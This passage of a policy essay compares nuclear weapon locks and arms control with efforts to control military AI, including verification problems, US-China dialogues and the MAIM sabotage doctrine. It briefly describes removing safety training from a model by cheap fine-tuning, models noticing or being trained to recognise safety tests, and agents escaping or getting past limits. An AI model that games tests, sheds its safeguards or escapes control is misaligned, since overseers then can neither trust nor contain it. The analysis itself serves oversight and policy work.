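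The third case is Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and it covers events up to 2003. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States worried that terrorists might get a Pakistani warhead. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on aid to Pakistan, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment, but had not handed over PALs. Some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks, and the same fear had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing them with China. Pakistan suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling its arsenal.

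Russia received much more help between 1994 and 2007. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security that let their weapons laboratories work together on complex technology. The engineers already knew each other from measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and the heads of the laboratories had exchanged visits in early 1992.

### What a blueprint leaves out

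Ding attributes the pattern to the complexity of the technology. A government can share a simple safeguard by describing it, but a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up by doing the work and can't fully write down. An engineer who has burned hundreds of components knows which odd test results to worry about, and has to teach that in person. The teacher must trust the student not to misuse what they see, and the student must trust the teacher not to plant a fault. Russian and American engineers had built up that trust, but there was less contact with China and even less with Pakistan.

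The Soviet and Chinese cases support this better than the obvious alternative, that governments help countries they get on with. Relations with Moscow in 1962 were far worse than relations with Beijing for most of the 1990s, yet Moscow got the help. The other two cases are harder to interpret. Russia in 1994 was poor and fairly friendly, so politics favoured sharing as much as the engineers' friendships did. Pakistan's case also involved a legal obstacle, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping any country outside its five recognised nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons, and lawyers could argue that a lock counts as help. With four cases, all involving the same supplier, it is hard to say how much of the pattern came from complexity.

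The evidence that the Soviet Union adopted locks is decent, but the evidence that it did so because of the Americans is much weaker. Blair, the former Minuteman officer, later described a Soviet system in which crews, including those on submarines, could not fire until the General Staff released codes. The US Navy had refused PALs on its own submarines. But Soviet leaders had always tightly controlled their warheads, at first having the KGB guard them, so they might have invented something similar anyway, and the American hints probably saved them some time at most.

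### Is there a lock for AI?

Jason Matheny, a former head of research for the US intelligence agencies who later became president of RAND, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He also served on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created. Its 2021 final report recommended that the United States discuss with Russia and China how AI might make a crisis more dangerous, and develop international standards for testing and using autonomous weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also draws on the PAL precedent, but warns that technical help could make China's AI more capable as well as safer. It suggests that the two countries instead discuss ways of managing risk and reporting incidents.

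The closest thing to a simple lock is probably a rule that an attack agent accepts only orders with its owner's digital signature, a code that the agent can check but that nobody can forge without a secret key. The mathematics has been public since the 1970s. A rival that knows the method still can't forge an order, so the United States could explain it without weakening its own agents. Other methods are more entangled with the system they protect:

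| Measure | Could a rival copy it from a description? | Would it improve the rival's attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed orders, or an expiry date | Yes | A little, by preventing hijacking |
| A barrier around the agent's network | Mostly, though details matter | Not directly |
| Tests for disobedience or deception | The tests, yes; judging the results takes experience | Somewhat, by exposing faults |
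| Training a model to follow instructions | The recipe, yes; good results take practice | A great deal |
| Reading a model's internal features | Only with work on that particular model | Possibly |

The fourth row is the most awkward because training on human feedback, which began partly as alignment research, is also a large part of what made language models useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. A government that taught a rival to do this better would also make the rival's agents better at carrying out attacks. The measures that are safest to share only limit what an agent can do, without changing its goals, and some of the agents in the 2026 incidents got past such limits.

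Refusing to share wouldn't protect much, though, because the basic method is public and Chinese companies already use it. The leading American developers could still add experience, particularly in judging whether a model behaved well because it is aligned or because it noticed the test. To pass on that skill, their staff would need to work beside Chinese colleagues and show them where the American models failed. By Ding's reasoning, this kind of help requires trust first.

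AI researchers have an advantage over bomb designers in sharing safety techniques, because many of them publish openly and attend the same conferences. Official contact may be harder to build. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a US non-profit, says competition between the United States and China has derailed their official work on nuclear security, ten years after they opened a joint centre for it outside Beijing. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026, as part of a dialogue that NTI says has been held several times since 2018. A similar dialogue on AI control could at least help experts meet before their governments need them to cooperate.

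### Passing an inspection and then deleting the safeguard

The Soviet Union wanted to control its own warheads, so once it understood the idea of locking them, it had no reason to cheat, and the United States never had to inspect the locks. An agreement to limit weapons is different, because each side would like the other to comply while keeping its own options open.

Nuclear inspectors usually have something to measure, but Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent. They give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors used a radiation detector to tell them apart by the different patterns of neutrons their warheads gave off. With AI, researchers who study the inside of models can't yet produce evidence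 of a model's future behaviour that experts on both sides would accept.

Even a perfect test would show only what the model was like that day. If inspectors visit a base on Monday and confirm that an attack agent won't touch hospital networks, a technician can load last month's version, which has no such limit, on Tuesday. Removing a limit from the model itself can also be easy. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for under twenty cents. Either change would be harder to see from outside than a missile factory reopening after an inspection, which would bring lorries to the site.

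Limits on autonomous drones would also be hard to verify. The small computer that guides a drone through the last stretch of a pilot's attack can often run software that picks its own targets, and an inspector who opened the casing would find the same parts either way. Ruling out a software change would require continuous access to the software on every drone, which no army at war would allow.

Inspectors can compute a short code from a model's file, and any change to the file changes the code. They can then check that a machine is running the approved version, provided they can trust the machine's report. That trust probably requires sealed chips that both countries helped design or at least examined. Counting chips and measuring a data centre's electricity use is more practical, since both are physical, but it would show how much computing a country is doing and very little about whether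 the country is doing it safely.

Inspection can also help an attacker. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a deal needs enough openness to expose cheating but not so much that it exposes a country to attack, and that for many weapons no level of openness meets both conditions. A cyber agent is close to the worst case, because an inspector who sees enough of it to confirm its limits may also learn which weaknesses it exploits, and the enemy could then repair them. The Biological Weapons Convention avoided this problem by having no inspectors, and the Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale.

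Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which aim for openness and cooperation without fixed limits. They also note the problem that AI can change a great deal during one round of negotiations, whereas nuclear weapons developed over decades.

### What governments have promised

Most government promises about military AI don't provide for inspection. The main American effort was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023 and revised that November. Countries that endorse it promise oversight of high-consequence uses by senior officials, legal reviews, a defined purpose for each system, and testing throughout the system's life. They also promise safeguards against unintended behaviour, such as the ability to switch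 off a deployed system that misbehaves.

Nearly sixty countries had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It isn't legally binding, and each country judges its own compliance. The first version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the revised version dropped this. The terms on testing and shutdown mostly protect the force that owns the weapon, so a sensible force would want them anyway. An endorsement is therefore weak evidence that a country changed any of its weapons, though it may help an officer seeking money for tests.

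The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At The Hague in February 2023, about sixty countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. The Seoul summit in September 2024 produced a more detailed "blueprint" that called for keeping humans involved in decisions on nuclear weapons. Sixty-one countries backed it, including the United States, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the twenty principles, which were still not binding, and neither the United States nor China signed, Reuters reported. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries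 do.

Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They set up no inspections and did not define human control. Keeping a person in the decision required neither side to give up much, as with the Soviet Perimeter system. The statement was still useful because each president made a commitment that his own officers can quote.

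### A decade of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running negotiations, on weapons that choose their own targets, take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the 1996 rules on self-destructing mines. A group of government experts had prepared what Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls "elements for an instrument". Campaigners hoped the convention's review conference in November 2026 would give negotiators one year to turn these elements into a protocol banning some weapons and regulating others. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts had agreed on the elements but not on whether the result should be legally binding.

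The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on the 21st, with negotiators still arguing over a few words. They agreed to work for two more years and left the legal question open. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the meeting. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections. All 128 parties have to agree, so any one can block a treaty. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

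Some observers and former officers told InfoCom that countries should be ready to consider negotiating outside the Geneva talks. Supporters of the landmine and cluster-munition bans took that approach and got strong treaties, but the largest military powers never joined. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably have the same result. It might still discourage smaller countries from buying the weapons and make exporters more careful, but the three governments that blocked binding rules in Geneva are among those most likely to use them.

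The deadlock persists partly because the proposed rules would mainly protect civilians but would require the states with the most advanced weapons to give up options in war.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China have found it easier to discuss accidents that could harm them both. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for de-escalating serious incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both parts, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

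An incident channel avoids much of the verification problem, because a government that warns its rival about an escaped agent usually wants to be believed. The hard part is setting up the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would need to agree on how bad an incident must be before one calls the other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

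Suppose an American military agent escapes from a secret operation inside a Chinese network. Warning China promptly might keep it from mistaking the damage for the start of a war, but would also mean admitting to the operation. Commanders would be tempted to wait and see whether anyone notices. The channel should therefore work better for a company's accident than for a military one, which is a serious limitation if armed forces run the most aggressive agents.

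In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). This goes a little beyond RAND's advice to share only protocols and incident reports, depending on how much detail the testers share. General advice on running a test would carry little risk. Sharing the scenarios that catch a deceptive model would be more useful, but a developer could also train a model to recognise them.

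After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him as saying that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

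Bessent's wording is vague. His first phrase covers any military decision, his second covers only major actions, and neither defines what a human has to do to be involved. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" was involved, and a swarm of small drones hunting trucks may not count as a major action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported nine days after the meeting that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

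Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, had already said that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. The formal models also predict trouble in close races.

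### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a way to restrain rivals that needs no trust or goodwill. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google who chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

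1. A state starts an AI project that could give it complete dominance.
2. Its rivals are in danger whatever happens. If the state loses control of the AI, everyone may suffer, and if it keeps control, it can dictate terms to them.
3. The rivals therefore threaten to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres.
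4. The state expects to lose its investment, so it doesn't try.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see some of what goes on inside them.

In the race models, a government neglects safety partly because its rivals bear much of the danger. Sabotage is attractive because it shifts some of that danger back to the government. If rivals can wreck its data centre, endangering them also puts its own programme at risk.

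The main objection is that nobody can reliably tell when to strike. Satellites can see a nuclear missile launch, but an AI project becomes threatening gradually and indoors, and looks much like commercial research as it does. Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance of making a real bid for dominance in a given year, and spies would detect 90 percent of such bids but raise a false alarm in 5 percent of years without one. Nearly three-quarters of their alarms would then be false. Waiting for certainty could mean acting too late, but a government that attacked on every alarm would mostly be bombing or hacking ordinary research, and its victim might well retaliate with something worse than sabotage.

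The sabotage might also fail. Even Stuxnet, an exceptionally well-prepared attack on one known plant, may have delayed Iran very little. A country that expected such attacks would copy its models to several sites and hide some of its computers. Openness about data centres would reduce the false alarms, but it would also help saboteurs find targets.

MAIM does even less to encourage alignment. Rivals have reason to sabotage a bid for dominance if the AI might escape its owner's control, and also if it is perfectly obedient, since the owner could then use a superintelligence against them however it liked. A government worried about sabotage could protect itself by slowing down or hiding the project, but making the AI safer would not remove its rivals' reason to sabotage it.
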